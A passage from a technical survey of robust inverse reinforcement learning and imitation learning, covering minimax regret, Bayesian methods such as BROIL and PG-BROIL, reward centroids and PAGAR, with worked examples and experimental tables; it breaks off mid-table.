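DrilDICE had the highest average in 28 of 30 robot datasets that over-represented certain states, actions or times. Best-case weights, which favour states that the learner already handles well, did almost as well as DrilDICE in Four Rooms but failed badly on Walker2d. Most of the gain in Four Rooms may therefore come from the balance equations rather than from preparing for the worst. Changing the penalty $D$ to another standard choice reduced DrilDICE's Walker2d score from 73.7 to 30.5.

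DrilDICE addresses a different problem from ROIL. It changes the weights on recordings, which matters only if the policy can't fit all of them. Reweighting also can't supply an action for a state that has no recording. In Four Rooms, Seo and colleagues added a sample from every state to avoid such gaps. Theory for large problems also tends to assume there are no such gaps. For example, *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (2026) proves guarantees for learning from recordings alone when the expert is optimal and the data meet a coverage condition.

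Other recent extensions let the adversary change the transition probabilities. *Balance Equation-based Distributionally Robust Offline Imitation Learning* (Agrawal, Jain and colleagues, 2025) judges the learner on the states that the expert's policy would visit under the worst such change. *When Dynamics Shift, Robust Task Inference Wins* (2026) uses a similar objective to choose among the behaviours of a pretrained model. Both methods count the expert's original action as correct after the change. In the two rooms with swapped wires, they would train the agent to keep pressing green, even if the expert had wanted to be in the kitchen.

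## Acting in an environment the expert never faced

In an earlier example, two rewards that led to the same choice of road in the old environment led to different choices once the expert's road closed. The usual road may also stay open but ice over, so that copying the expert is still possible but no longer sensible. Lazzati and Metelli give the common example of a robot that learns from demonstrations in a simulator and then works in the real world, often under extra constraints.

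*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves that for any change in the transition probabilities, however small, there are rewards that fit the same expert behaviour but have different optimal policies after the change. Suppose a worn-out button leads to the kitchen half the time and to the hall the other half. One reward gives 1 for reaching the kitchen with the button, and another gives 1 for reaching the hall with it. Both make a press worth ½ on average, so the expert's use of the button can't distinguish them. After a repair, the button always leads to the kitchen, and a press is worth 1 under the first reward and 0 under the second. The theorem covers every model of the expert in which only such averages affect behaviour.

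Policies that are optimal under different rewards may still earn nearly the same return, so the designer also needs to know how much return a policy can lose because the reward is ambiguous.

### Three destinations

Suppose an agent makes one trip and receives a reward between 0 and 1 that depends only on its destination. The expert could reach X or Y, but not Z, and chose X. If the expert was optimal, the rewards satisfy $x\ge y$, while $z$ can be anything between 0 and 1.

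If X and Y are available again, going to X has zero regret under every feasible reward.

Now suppose only Y and Z are available, and the agent goes to Y with probability $q$. Its regret is $(1-q)(y-z)$ if Y is better and $q(z-y)$ if Z is better. Either gap can be as large as 1, because the rewards $(1,1,0)$ and $(1,0,1)$ for X, Y and Z both fit the expert's choice. The worst regret is therefore the larger of $1-q$ and $q$, which is smallest at $q=\tfrac12$, where it equals 0.5. A learner that picked one feasible reward and planned with it could go to the wrong place every time and have a regret of 1.

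If the designer then learns that Y is at least as good as Z, the agent can go to Y with zero regret, even though it still doesn't know what any of the destinations is worth.

| Destinations available | What the designer knows | Minimax-regret choice | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| X and Y | $x\ge y$ | X | 0 |
| Y and Z | $x\ge y$ | Y or Z, half the time each | 0.5 |
| Y and Z | $x\ge y\ge z$ | Y | 0 |
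| X, Y and Z | $x\ge y$ | X or Z, half the time each | 0.5 |

In the last row, the agent can still do exactly what the expert did, but copying the expert has a worst-case regret of 1 because Z may be worth 1 and X worth 0. Adding a new option can therefore make the demonstration inadequate even when every old option remains.

A new constraint, however, can rule out the expert's policy without creating ambiguity. Suppose the agent can reach only X and Y. A trip to X uses two litres of fuel, a trip to Y uses none, and the agent may use at most one litre per trip on average. Always going to X breaks this limit. Going to X half the time and to Y otherwise has zero regret, because $x\ge y$ under every feasible reward and the agent visits X as often as the fuel limit allows.

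### Measuring what the demonstrations leave open

*On the Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, the January 2025 version of Lazzati and Metelli's paper on robustness, introduced a general framework for such calculations. Each piece of feedback is again a constraint on the true reward, and the feasible set $\mathcal R_F$ contains the rewards that satisfy every constraint. The feedback may come from several environments, provided they all share the same reward.

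The application is what the designer wants to do with the reward. It consists of a set of possible outputs $x$ and a loss $\mathcal L(r,x)$, which measures how bad it is to choose $x$ if $r$ is the true reward.

| Application | Output | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Plan in a new environment | A policy | Best return there minus the policy's return |
| Plan under a new cost limit | A policy within the limit | Best return within the limit minus the policy's return |
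| Compare two policies | A number | Distance from the true difference in return |
| Learn the reward itself | A reward | Distance from the true reward |

The robust choice is the output with the smallest worst-case loss, and the loss that remains is

$$\mathcal I=\min_x\max_{r\in\mathcal R_F}\mathcal L(r,x).$$

Lazzati and Metelli call $\mathcal I$ the uninformativeness of the feedback for the application. The expert's trip to X has uninformativeness 0 for choosing between X and Y and 0.5 for choosing between Y and Z.

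Skalse and colleagues had used a stricter test, which requires every feasible reward to give the same answer. Suppose action 1 earns 1 and action 2 earns 0 under one reward, while they earn 0.9 and 1 under another. The feedback fails the test because the two rewards have different optimal actions. But an agent that always takes action 1 has a regret of at most 0.1, and taking it with probability 10/11 reduces the worst-case regret to about 0.09. Lazzati and Metelli, who give this example, recommend an equal mixture of the two actions, but this is a mistake because its regret is 0.5 under the first reward.

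The designer can also use the measure to decide what feedback to collect next. Lazzati and Metelli define the information gain of new feedback as the reduction in $\mathcal I$, and choose the feedback with the largest worst-case gain over the possible answers. When the agent must choose between Y and Z, asking which of them is better removes the whole 0.5, whatever the answer. Asking whether X is at least as good as Z may remove nothing, because if the answer is yes, the rewards $(1,1,0)$ and $(1,0,1)$ both remain feasible.

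A stronger assumption about the expert, like a tighter tolerance, can lower $\mathcal I$ without any new evidence. Lazzati and Metelli would accept a stronger assumption only if it still seems realistic, because it replaces an error they can calculate with one they can't.

When the output has to be a reward, for example because a separate planner will use it, the best choice may be a reward that the feedback rules out. Suppose Y and Z are worth 1 and 0 under one feasible reward and 0 and 1 under another, and a third destination, W, is worth 0.5 under both. A planner given either feasible reward could lose 1 if the other is correct, whereas a planner given a reward that ranks W highest loses at most 0.5. Yet neither feasible reward, nor any weighted average of the two, makes W the single best destination.

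### Rob-ReL

Computing $\mathcal I$ for planning is hard in general, because regret is convex in the reward. Lazzati and Metelli's reward centroids avoid this computation by planning with an average of the feasible rewards, but without a worst-case guarantee. Their robust algorithm, Rob-ReL, handles an easier application, estimating how much better one policy is than another.

For policies $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$, the difference $J(\pi_1,r)-J(\pi_2,r)$ is linear in the reward. Let $M$ and $m$ be its largest and smallest values over the feasible set. The midpoint $(M+m)/2$ is the estimate with the smallest worst-case error, which is $(M-m)/2$.

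The constraint on a demonstrator, $J^*(r)-J(\pi_E,r)\le t$, also contains the convex function $J^*$, but it causes no difficulty there. The rewards that keep a convex function below a limit form a convex set, and efficient methods can maximise or minimise a linear function over such a set. Rob-ReL works as follows:

1. Estimate from recordings how often each policy visits each state-action pair, and explore the demonstrators' environments to estimate their transitions.
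2. To find $M$, start from the zero reward and repeatedly adjust it to increase the difference between the two policies, with a penalty for each violated constraint.
3. At each step, plan for the current reward to see how far each demonstrator falls short, then raise the penalties on violated constraints and relax the others.
4. Average the rewards from all the steps and calculate the difference under that average.
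5. Repeat with the difference decreasing instead of increasing, to find $m$.

With probability $1-\delta$, the estimate is within $\mathcal I+\epsilon$ of the true difference, and the reported value of $\mathcal I$ is itself accurate to within $\epsilon$. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the number of recordings needed for each policy is of order

$$\frac{SAH^5}{\epsilon^2\xi^2}\log\frac1\delta,$$

for $S$ states, $A$ actions and $H$ steps. Here $\xi$ measures how much room the constraints leave: some reward must satisfy all of them with at least $\xi$ to spare. No demonstrator can do better than optimal, so a demonstrator with tolerance $t$ leaves at most $t$ to spare. The guarantee therefore doesn't apply when the designer assumes an exactly optimal expert, and a very small tolerance requires a lot of data.

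In the experiment, an agent travels for five steps along a three-lane road with balls, squares and triangles on it. A simulated person, Alice, values them at 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2. The task is to estimate how much Alice prefers always steering right to always steering left. Rob-ReL received one demonstration and two policy comparisons, all from other stretches of road, and three trajectory comparisons.

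The true difference was 0.39. Rob-ReL found that the feedback was consistent with differences from −0.62 to 1.02, so it estimated 0.20, with a worst-case error of 0.82. An arbitrary feasible reward could have given an error of up to 1.64. Rob-ReL's actual error was only 0.19, but the range includes zero, so the feedback doesn't determine which policy Alice prefers. The experiment used the exact policies and transition probabilities, so it doesn't test how accurate Rob-ReL is with limited data.

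A designer could also use the two endpoints to choose between the policies. Steering right with probability $p$ has a regret of up to $1.02(1-p)$ if Alice prefers right and $0.62p$ if Alice prefers left. Both are about 0.39 when $p\approx0.62$. But this regret compares the agent only with the better of the two policies, whereas in general planning the agent can be compared with any policy. Rob-ReL also needs recordings of both policies in the target environment, so it can compare behaviours that someone has already tried there but can't find new ones.

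### Choosing where to watch the expert

Cao and colleagues showed that watching a noisy expert in two sufficiently different environments can determine the reward up to a constant. In *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Rolland and colleagues ask when a reward that fits an expert in two environments also gives an optimal policy in a third, which is easier than identifying the reward completely. They prove that the reward transfers if the transition matrices satisfy a commutativity condition (roughly, that the order of multiplication doesn't matter). They also give an example where the matrices don't satisfy this condition and their requirement for transfer fails.

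*Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) gives conditions under which a reward recovered from two experts with sufficiently different dynamics transfers to any dynamics. With one expert, its conditions guarantee transfer only to small changes in the dynamics.

In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues let the learner choose the environments in which the expert gives demonstrations. A robotics lab, for example, can easily change an object's friction or mass, while each demonstration takes up a skilled operator's time. In each round, the learner picks one environment from a fixed list and asks for demonstrations there. It then estimates a single reward, which is used to plan a policy for every environment on the list. The aim is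 to minimise the largest shortfall that any of these policies has under the true reward.

The method takes the worst case over environments rather than rewards. It is designed to narrow the set of feasible rewards, not to hedge between them as minimax regret does.

The method assumes that the true reward is linear in known features and that the expert is noisily rational with a known noise level. An environment is informative about a direction in the space of reward weights if changing the weights in that direction would change the expert's behaviour in that environment. The learner first visits the environments in turn to get a rough estimate. It then picks the environment that would add the most information relative to what it already has.

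For example, suppose the learner has 10 units of information about one feature's weight and 1 unit about another's. Environment A would add 2 units about the first weight, and environment B would add 0.5 units about each. The largest relative gains are $2/10=0.2$ for A and $0.5/1=0.5$ for B, so the learner chooses B, even though A offers more information in total.

After the warm-up, the largest shortfall across the listed environments shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/N$, where $N$ is the total number of demonstrations. The number of environments affects only the length of the warm-up. An environment outside the list has an extra error that more demonstrations can't remove. This error comes from parts of the reward that matter in the new environment but don't affect the expert's behaviour in any of the listed ones, such as the value of Z when the expert can never go there.

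Villin and colleagues tested the method on random environments with 20 states and 5 actions. The learner received 100 demonstrations from a list of ten environments and was then tested in 1,000 new environments. In one type of list, the environments were all about equally different from one another, while in the other some were much more alike than others. The table gives the largest shortfall in the new environments, multiplied by 100.

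| Method | Evenly diverse list | Unevenly diverse list |
|---|---|---|
| Active choice, no warm-up | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Active choice after a warm-up | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Earlier adaptive method (Buening and colleagues) | 3.32 | 16.52 |
| Each environment in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Reward learned in one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Behaviour cloning in one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |

Active choice helped most when the list of environments was uneven, because visiting each one equally often wastes demonstrations on near-duplicates. In the last two rows, planning with a reward learned in one environment transferred worse than copying the expert's actions. The version without a warm-up did best, but the theoretical guarantee doesn't cover it. The warm-up that the theory requires depends on the unknown reward, so the experiments used a third of the demonstrations for it.

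In a second test, with 100 mazes, active choice without a warm-up did as well after 20 demonstrations as visiting the mazes in turn did after 100 demonstrations. It often chose mazes in which walls blocked every goal. These mazes were informative because the expert's random wandering showed that no reachable square was worth more than another.

### Learning the reward and the new policy together

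A learner may have demonstrations from only one environment, along with some recordings of how the target environment responds to actions. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hao, van der Laan and colleagues, 2026) studies how to combine the two datasets. The obvious method estimates the reward from the demonstrations and then plans with it as if it were exact. The paper's coupled method instead solves the equations for the expert's reward and the target policy's values together.

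The two methods give the same answer with unlimited data. With limited data, any error in fitting the source equations changes the separate method's estimated values in the target by a proportional amount. In the coupled method, this direct effect cancels, and the leading error terms that remain come from estimating the transitions in each environment, which affects both methods.

Hao and colleagues assume that the expert is noisily rational, that the reward is the same in both environments, and that the recordings cover the states and actions that matter in the target. They prove bounds on the regret, but halving these bounds takes about sixteen times as much data. The method solves a minimax problem in which the adversary searches for violations of the equations instead of choosing a reward.

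The experiment used a simulator of sepsis treatment with 128 patient states and 8 treatment combinations. The target differed from the source in how patients responded, in the discount factor and in the temperature, which sets how random the policy is. The learner had 2,500 recorded episodes from the expert and 25,000 from the target.

| Target temperature | Squared value error, separate | Squared value error, coupled | Regret, separate | Regret, coupled |
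|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 5.41 | 3.17 | 0.171 | 0.168 |
| 0.2 | 4.06 | 1.02 | 0.0595 | 0.0570 |
| 0.4 | 1.60 | 0.59 | 0.0554 | 0.0546 |

The coupled method estimated action values much more accurately, but regret fell by only 1% to 4%. A policy depends on the differences between the values of actions in the same state, so an error that shifts all those values equally doesn't change the policy.

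Both methods first remove the reward ambiguity by assumption. The designer fixes the average reward of a reference policy in each state, here the policy of giving no treatment, and this selects one reward from the feasible set. In the two-room example, the noisy expert who presses green nine times in ten fits both a reward of 2.2 per green press and a reward of 4.4 per step in the kitchen. Assuming that pressing red earns a reward of 0 in both rooms leaves only the reward for pressing green, while assuming that it earns 4.4 in the kitchen and 0 in the hall leaves only the reward for being in the kitchen.

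After someone swaps the wires, the best actions under these two rewards are opposite, and a better estimate of either reward wouldn't help. A designer who can't justify one assumption over the other can keep both rewards in the set. For an agent that starts in the hall, pressing each button half the time minimises the worst-case regret, which is 2.2. Planning with the wrong reward would give a regret of 4.4.

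## Trading worst-case protection for average performance

Pressing each button half the time gives a regret of 2.2 under either reward. If the designer is 99% sure that the expert wanted to be in the kitchen, always pressing red gives an expected regret of only 0.044 (1% of 4.4). A worst-case method still chooses the even mixture, because its objective doesn't depend on how likely each reward is.

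### The conservatism objection

Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, argue that planning for the worst reward makes agents too cautious. Their examples are a robot that never crosses an unfamiliar patch of red floor because it could be lava, and a car that never merges onto a busy highway. They also object that the adversary in Syed, Bowling and Schapire's linear program can pick a reward that contradicts the demonstrations. A method that first removes the rewards the demonstrations rule out avoids the second problem but not the first, because it still treats every reward in the feasible set alike.

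In the two-route example, the minimax-regret policy takes the expert's route on a third of trips, however likely $w_2$ is to be the true reward. If the probability of $w_2$ were one in a million, this mixture would still lose 6.67 per trip on average, while copying the expert would lose 0.00002.

One reply is that the true reward stays the same from trip to trip, so losses don't even out over time as they can in an average over possible rewards. If the true reward is $w_2$, an agent that copies the expert loses 20 on every trip. How much this matters depends on the stakes. Brown and colleagues would have a car treat an unknown object on the road as a hazard, but they see little reason for a vacuuming robot to avoid an unfamiliar floor pattern. The other main reply is that the designer may have no probabilities with which to compute an average.

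### Why average regret depends only on the mean reward

Suppose the designer does have a probability for each reward, and let $\bar r$ be the mean reward. The return is linear in the reward, so

$$\mathbb E\big[J^*(r)-J(\pi,r)\big]=\mathbb E\big[J^*(r)\big]-J(\pi,\bar r).$$

The first term on the right doesn't depend on the policy, so minimising expected regret is the same as ordinary planning with the mean reward. The same argument works if the benchmark is the expert's return or zero. All three objectives therefore have the same optimal policies when averaged over rewards, although their worst-case versions had different ones.

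If $w_1$ has probability 0.9 and $w_2$ has probability 0.1, the expert's route is worth 97 on average and the other route 90, so the agent always takes the expert's route. Its expected regret is 2. It would switch only if the probability of $w_2$ rose above one third.

### Probabilities from demonstrations

Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, which Deepak Ramachandran and Eyal Amir introduced in 2007, starts with a prior probability for each reward and updates it using the demonstrations $D$. With a Boltzmann expert, the updated probabilities, called the posterior, are

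$$P(r\mid D)\;\propto\;P(r)\prod_{(s,a)\in D}\frac{e^{Q^*_r(s,a)/\beta}}{\sum_{b}e^{Q^*_r(s,b)/\beta}}.$$

Suppose the designer starts with equal probabilities for $w_1$ and $w_2$ and sets the noise to $\beta=8.4$. The expert would take its route 77% of the time under $w_1$ and 8.5% of the time under $w_2$. Seeing the expert take that route once raises the probability of $w_1$ to 0.90, and a second time raises it to 0.99. The formula treats each choice as independent evidence, so the designer would become too confident if the expert repeated a route out of habit.

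Demonstrations can't change the odds between two rewards that predict the same behaviour. In the two rooms, a reward of 2.2 per green press and one of 4.4 per step in the kitchen make every recorded press equally likely, so their relative odds stay at their prior value. After the swap, a prior that puts 51% on the kitchen reward makes the agent press red every time, however many demonstrations it has seen.

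For most problems there is no formula for the posterior, so Ramachandran and Amir drew samples from it. They used Markov chain Monte Carlo, which repeatedly proposes a small change to the reward and accepts or rejects it based on how well the new reward fits the prior and the data. Checking the fit requires solving a planning problem for each proposal, which makes the method slow.

### Averaging over the worst tail

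Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average outcome over the worst cases, taken as a chosen fraction of all cases. At 100% it is the ordinary average, and as the fraction shrinks towards zero it approaches the worst case. The table shows the CVaR of regret in the two-route example, where $w_1$ has probability 0.9.

| Fraction averaged | Copying the expert | Expert's route a third of the time | Best $p$ |
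|---|---|---|---|
| All cases | 2 | 6.67 | 1 |
| Worst 50% | 4 | 6.67 | 1 |
| Worst 30% | 6.67 | 6.67 | Anything from 1/3 to 1 |
| Worst 20% | 10 | 6.67 | 1/3 |
| Worst 10% | 20 | 6.67 | 1/3 |

For example, an agent that copies the expert loses 20 in the worst 10% of cases and nothing in the next 40%, so its average loss over the worst 50% is 4.

CVaR is also a worst case over probabilities. Averaging over the worst 20% gives the same result as letting an adversary multiply the probability of any reward by up to five, as long as the probabilities still sum to 1. The adversary can then raise the probability of $w_2$ from 0.1 to 0.5, which is above the one-third threshold, so hedging is better than copying. Averaging over the worst 50% lets the adversary raise it only to 0.2, so copying remains best. Unlike a pure worst case, CVaR takes account of how likely each reward is, so evidence can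 change the choice. If a second demonstration cuts the probability of $w_2$ to about 0.01, the agent hedges only when averaging over less than about the worst 3.5%.

The benchmark matters again when the designer optimises the average over only the worst outcomes. Maximising the average of the worst 20% of returns gives $p=0$, and minimising the average of the worst 20% of expert-relative regrets gives $p=1$, the same choices as in the pure worst case.

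Value at risk, an older measure, uses the cut-off at the edge of the tail instead of the average inside it. With a 20% tail, the cut-off for copying the expert is a regret of zero, so the measure does not reflect the 10% chance of losing 20. Brown and colleagues reject it for this reason and because optimising a policy for it is NP-hard.

### BROIL

Brown and colleagues' method, Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning (BROIL), combines the average and the tail. Let $\psi(\pi,r)$ be a measure of how well the policy does under reward $r$. BROIL solves

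$$\max_\pi\;\lambda\,\mathbb E[\psi(\pi,r)]+(1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha[\psi(\pi,r)],$$

where $\alpha=0.95$ means the worst 5% of rewards. At $\lambda=1$ the agent plans for the mean reward, and at $\lambda=0$ it considers only the tail. The measure $\psi$ can be the return or the return minus the expert's. Brown and colleagues call the second version baseline regret, and it uses the expert's feature totals estimated from the recordings.

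With sampled rewards $r_1,\dots,r_N$, each with probability $p_i$, the problem becomes a linear program. It chooses an occupancy $d$, a cut-off $\sigma$ and a shortfall $z_i$ for each sample to

$$\text{maximise }\;\lambda\sum_i p_i\psi_i(d)+(1-\lambda)\Big(\sigma-\frac{1}{1-\alpha}\sum_i p_iz_i\Big)$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad z_i\ge\sigma-\psi_i(d),\qquad z_i\ge0,$$

along with the balance equations. Here $\psi_i(d)$ is $r_i\cdot d$ minus the benchmark for $r_i$. Only samples on which the policy scores below $\sigma$ have a positive shortfall, so the bracket is the average over the tail. Given the sampled rewards, a laptop solved the program for a grid of 3,600 states in about two minutes.

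Brown and colleagues test only the two versions above, but the same program could handle regret relative to the best policy. The benchmark for each sample would be $J^*(r_i)$, a constant already computed in the sampler's planning step. Sampling avoids the hard search for the worst reward in a polytope, but a finite sample may not contain that reward.

The first experiment, in 2020, had no demonstrations. A factory machine aged through four states, and in each the agent could replace parts or do nothing. Doing nothing had a low average cost but a small chance of a very high cost, which grew as the machine aged. With 2,000 sampled rewards and $\alpha=0.99$, the agent that planned for the mean reward never replaced anything. The agent with $\lambda=0$ sometimes replaced parts in the second and third states and always did in the fourth. Intermediate values of $\lambda$ greatly improved returns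 in the worst-case tail while slightly lowering the average return.

In the second experiment, one demonstration in a small grid avoided red cells on the way to an exit but didn't show what to do from the top right, where the shortest path crossed red. Brown and colleagues drew 2,000 rewards from the posterior and set $\alpha=0.95$. The mean-reward agent took the shortcut. At $\lambda=0$, the baseline-regret version avoided red, while the return-based version crossed one red cell. It did so because white cells might be penalised too, and a longer path would cross more of them.

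BROIL beat maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning and Syed, Bowling and Schapire's linear program on average and tail performance. But Brown and colleagues scored all the methods on the posterior that BROIL had optimised, which gave BROIL an advantage. They also allowed feature weights of either sign in the linear program, which turns it into a method for matching the expert's feature totals.

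### A policy-gradient version

The linear program needs a finite set of states and known transitions. Javed, Brown and colleagues (2021), in *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, removed both requirements with PG-BROIL, which repeats four steps:

1. Run the current policy and record its trajectories.
2. Score the same trajectories under every sampled reward.
3. Find the cut-off $\sigma$ that separates the tail from the rest.
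4. Improve the policy by reinforcement learning, giving extra weight to the rewards in the tail.

The probability of a reward is multiplied by $\lambda$ if the reward is outside the tail and by $\lambda+(1-\lambda)/(1-\alpha)$ if it is in the tail. With $\lambda=0.5$ and $\alpha=0.9$, these factors are 0.5 and 5.5, so a reward in the tail counts eleven times as much as an equally probable one outside it. Scoring the trajectories under many rewards takes more computation but no extra interaction with the environment.

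Javed and colleagues first tested PG-BROIL with known priors. In one task, a robot could take a shortcut through a grey region that changed its reward by −500, −40, 0, 40 or 50, with probabilities of 5%, 5%, 20%, 30% and 40%. The average change is +5, but the average over the worst 10% is −270. The robot took the shortcut when $\lambda$ was high and went around the region when it was low. Training became unstable near $\lambda=0$, where the policy did worse than at $\lambda=0.2$ both on average and in the worst cases.

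In another task, an agent balanced a pole on a cart and earned a reward of $b$ times the cart's position, where $b$ could be anywhere from −1 to 0.2. The left side was better on average, but a cautious agent stayed in the middle, where it was certain to earn zero. Part of this caution comes from measuring return instead of regret. If the track runs from −1 to 1 and we ignore the time it takes to move, the minimax-regret position is −2/3.

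The next tests used human preferences between pairs of demonstrations. In TrashBot, a robot had to collect rubbish without entering a grey border, and it learned from three comparisons. In Reacher, a robot arm had to reach a target, sometimes with a region in its path that no demonstration had entered. PBRL plans for the most likely reward, while Bayesian REX plans for the mean reward under the same posterior as PG-BROIL. RAIL is a version of GAIL that avoids bad trajectories.

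| Method | TrashBot, rubbish collected | TrashBot, steps in grey | Reacher, steps in unknown region | Reacher, steps at target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 3.4 | 2.7 | 11.3 | 39.9 |
| GAIL | 2.2 | 3.7 | 2.3 | 5.1 |
| RAIL | 1.1 | 2.2 | 2.1 | 4.6 |
| PBRL | 2.6 | 1.2 | 28.4 | 16.8 |
| Bayesian REX | 1.6 | 1.2 | 13.5 | 94.5 |
| PG-BROIL | 8.4 | 0.1 | 1.7 | 102.0 |

In TrashBot, hedging improved performance on the actual task. The better demonstrations spent more time in the white area, so the mean reward was about as high for being there as for collecting rubbish, and an agent could score well by staying in that area. Many of the sampled rewards penalised the white area, so PG-BROIL couldn't rely on this. In a third test, the Atari game Boxing, PG-BROIL scored 23.9, while the other methods scored between −15.0 and 1.7.

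Javed and colleagues report the best value of $\lambda$ for TrashBot (0.8) and Boxing (0.3), but a designer who doesn't know the true reward couldn't pick $\lambda$ this way. In Reacher, they count steps in the unknown region as failures, although the demonstrations contained no evidence that the region was bad. PG-BROIL behaves cautiously there, much like Huang and colleagues' agent on unfamiliar terrain.

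### The price of caution with a more accurate posterior

A tail average depends on the posterior giving realistic probabilities to unusual rewards. In *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues measured how well several methods do this on 100 random 8×8 grids, with five short demonstrations each. AVRIL, a fast method from 2021, was badly overconfident, and its 90% intervals contained the true reward only 52% of the time. For their own method, QVIRL, the figure was 90%. QVIRL learns a distribution over the optimal action values $Q^*$ and derives the rewards from them with the Bellman equation, so it doesn't have to plan for each candidate reward.

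They then compared policies that maximised return under the mean reward with policies that maximised the average return over the worst 10% of the posterior. The last two columns use the posterior from ValueWalk, a slower sampling method that served as the reference. Scores are measured under the true reward, on a scale where random behaviour scores 0 and the best policy scores 100.

| Method and objective | True reward | Posterior average | Worst 10% |
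|---|---|---|---|
| ValueWalk, mean | 75.4 | 112.1 | 59.9 |
| ValueWalk, worst 10% | 75.8 | 107.7 | 62.1 |
| QVIRL, mean | 70.8 | 106.4 | 49.0 |
| QVIRL, worst 10% | 66.9 | 89.6 | 49.7 |

With the reference posterior, caution improved the tail by 2.2 points and lowered the average by 4.4. With QVIRL, it lowered the average by 16.8 points and improved the tail by only 0.7, well within the margin of error. Planning for the mean reward was therefore nearly as safe in these grids and often better. The truly optimal policy scored −4.1 on the worst 10% because it crossed states that the demonstrations gave little information about.

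QVIRL also learned two Atari games from raw pixels, which no Bayesian method had done before, and performed almost as well as IQ-Learn, a strong method that fits a single reward. Bajgar and colleagues tested the cautious policies only on the grids.

### Reward centroids

In September 2025, Lazzati and Metelli sorted the methods for acting in a new environment into three groups. Best-case methods pick any feasible reward and plan as if it were true. Worst-case methods minimise the largest regret over a bounded part of the feasible set, and average-case methods minimise expected regret under a prior. They consider best-case methods too optimistic and worst-case methods potentially too conservative and hard to compute, so they choose the average-case approach.

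Ramachandran and Amir had proposed a prior that gives every reward in a cube the same probability. This prior can favour some policies before the designer sees any demonstrations. As in the earlier two-state example, a third of the rewards in the cube may favour one policy and a sixth another, which makes the first policy twice as likely to be favoured as the second. Lazzati and Metelli instead spread the probability evenly over the set they had built to remove this bias.

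The centroid, which is the mean of the feasible rewards under this prior, has a simple formula for each of three models of the expert. The table omits constants and positive scale factors, which don't affect planning. The two formulas for noisy experts assume that the expert visits every state.

| Model of the expert | Centroid |
|---|---|
| Optimal and deterministic | 1 for the expert's action and 0 for the others in visited states; $1/A$ for every action elsewhere |
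| Maximises reward plus a randomness bonus | $\log\pi_E(a\mid s)$ |
| Boltzmann | $\log\dfrac{\pi_E(a\mid s)}{\max_{a'}\pi_E(a'\mid s)}$ |

The formulas follow from the description of the feasible set. Every feasible reward is a shaping term in $V$ plus a term for how good each action is. The prior weights $V$ and $-V$ equally, so the shaping terms average to zero. This leaves only the action term, which depends on which actions the expert took, not on the states they led to.

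In the two rooms, the centroid for an optimal expert is therefore a reward of 1 for pressing green and 0 for pressing red. If someone swaps the wires, the agent keeps pressing green, even if the expert wanted to be in the kitchen. The set still contains reward functions that favour the kitchen, but others cancel them in the average.

Lazzati and Metelli's simulations show the same pattern. They used 10×10 grids and reversed the effect of the arrow actions in the new environment. Planning with the centroid gave nearly the same behaviour as a policy that reproduced the expert's state-action visits as closely as possible. The main difference was that the centroid weighted all visited states equally, while the copying policy gave more weight to states the expert visited often. So this method for generalising behaviour largely replays the demonstrated actions in the new environment. Lazzati and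 Metelli also acknowledge that Justin Fu and coauthors had already shown that the $\log\pi_E$ reward could lead to errors in new environments.

The centroid is at least easy to estimate, since it requires no model of the transitions. For an optimal expert, $\log(n/\delta)/q$ recordings are enough to recover it exactly with probability $1-\delta$, where $n$ is the number of states the expert visits and $q$ is the chance that a recording includes the rarest of them. With 50 states, $q=0.05$ and $\delta=0.05$, that is about 140 recordings. The method works only for finite sets of states and actions. Kim and colleagues use a related idea to choose among the rewards that fit their imperfect demonstrators.

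### When no prior can be justified

Lazzati and Metelli had earlier defended minimising worst-case regret by arguing that demonstrations don't supply a prior. In the paper on centroids, they still don't claim to know how likely each reward is, and they describe their prior as a mathematical tool. Expected regret under such a prior doesn't predict how much the agent will lose. A worst-case bound holds whatever the probabilities are, as long as the true reward is in the set.

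The defence of minimising worst-case regret is strongest for rewards that fit the demonstrations equally well, because no amount of data can correct a bad prior over them. But this approach also involves arbitrary choices, because the policy depends on how the designer bounds the set of possible rewards. A designer with evidence about the probabilities, such as repair records for similar machines, has little reason to ignore it.

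A designer who wants to minimise expected regret often needs only rough probabilities. In the two-route example, copying the expert is the better choice whenever the probability of $w_2$ is below one third, so the designer can judge whether it is below that threshold without knowing that it is exactly 0.1.

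## Minimising worst-case regret with neural networks

PG-BROIL trains a neural network on many sampled rewards at once, but it needs a probability for each of them. A designer without these probabilities can minimise worst-case regret instead, but in a large task they can neither list the plausible rewards nor plan exactly for any one of them. *PAGAR* (Zhou and Li, 2023) proposes using one neural network to search for the worst reward and another to learn a rival policy, which shows how well an agent could do under that reward. The NeurIPS version, *Rethinking Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), sets out the theory and experiments.

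Zhou and Li say they want to align the agent with the task and not only with the data. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning looks for the reward that best explains the demonstrations. An agent that optimises this reward can still fail at the task, for example because there are few demonstrations, the environment has changed, or the method makes a false assumption about the expert. They call the reward misaligned when this happens.

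### Tasks and aligned rewards

Zhou and Li define failure in terms of a task, which they specify without using a reward. A task consists of a set of policies $\Pi$, a partial order that ranks them, and a non-empty set $\Pi_{acc}$ of acceptable policies. The partial order may leave some pairs unranked, but every acceptable policy must rank at least as high as every unacceptable one.

A reward is aligned with the task if every acceptable policy earns more than every unacceptable policy. Suppose a delivery robot can follow one of four policies. A hands the parcel over, B leaves it at the door, C leaves it with a neighbour, and D throws it over the fence. The designer prefers A to B and B to C, and would accept any of these three.

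| Policy | Acceptable | Return under $r_1$ | Return under $r_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 95 | 75 |
| B | Yes | 100 | 50 |
| C | Yes | 70 | 40 |
| D | No | 20 | 80 |

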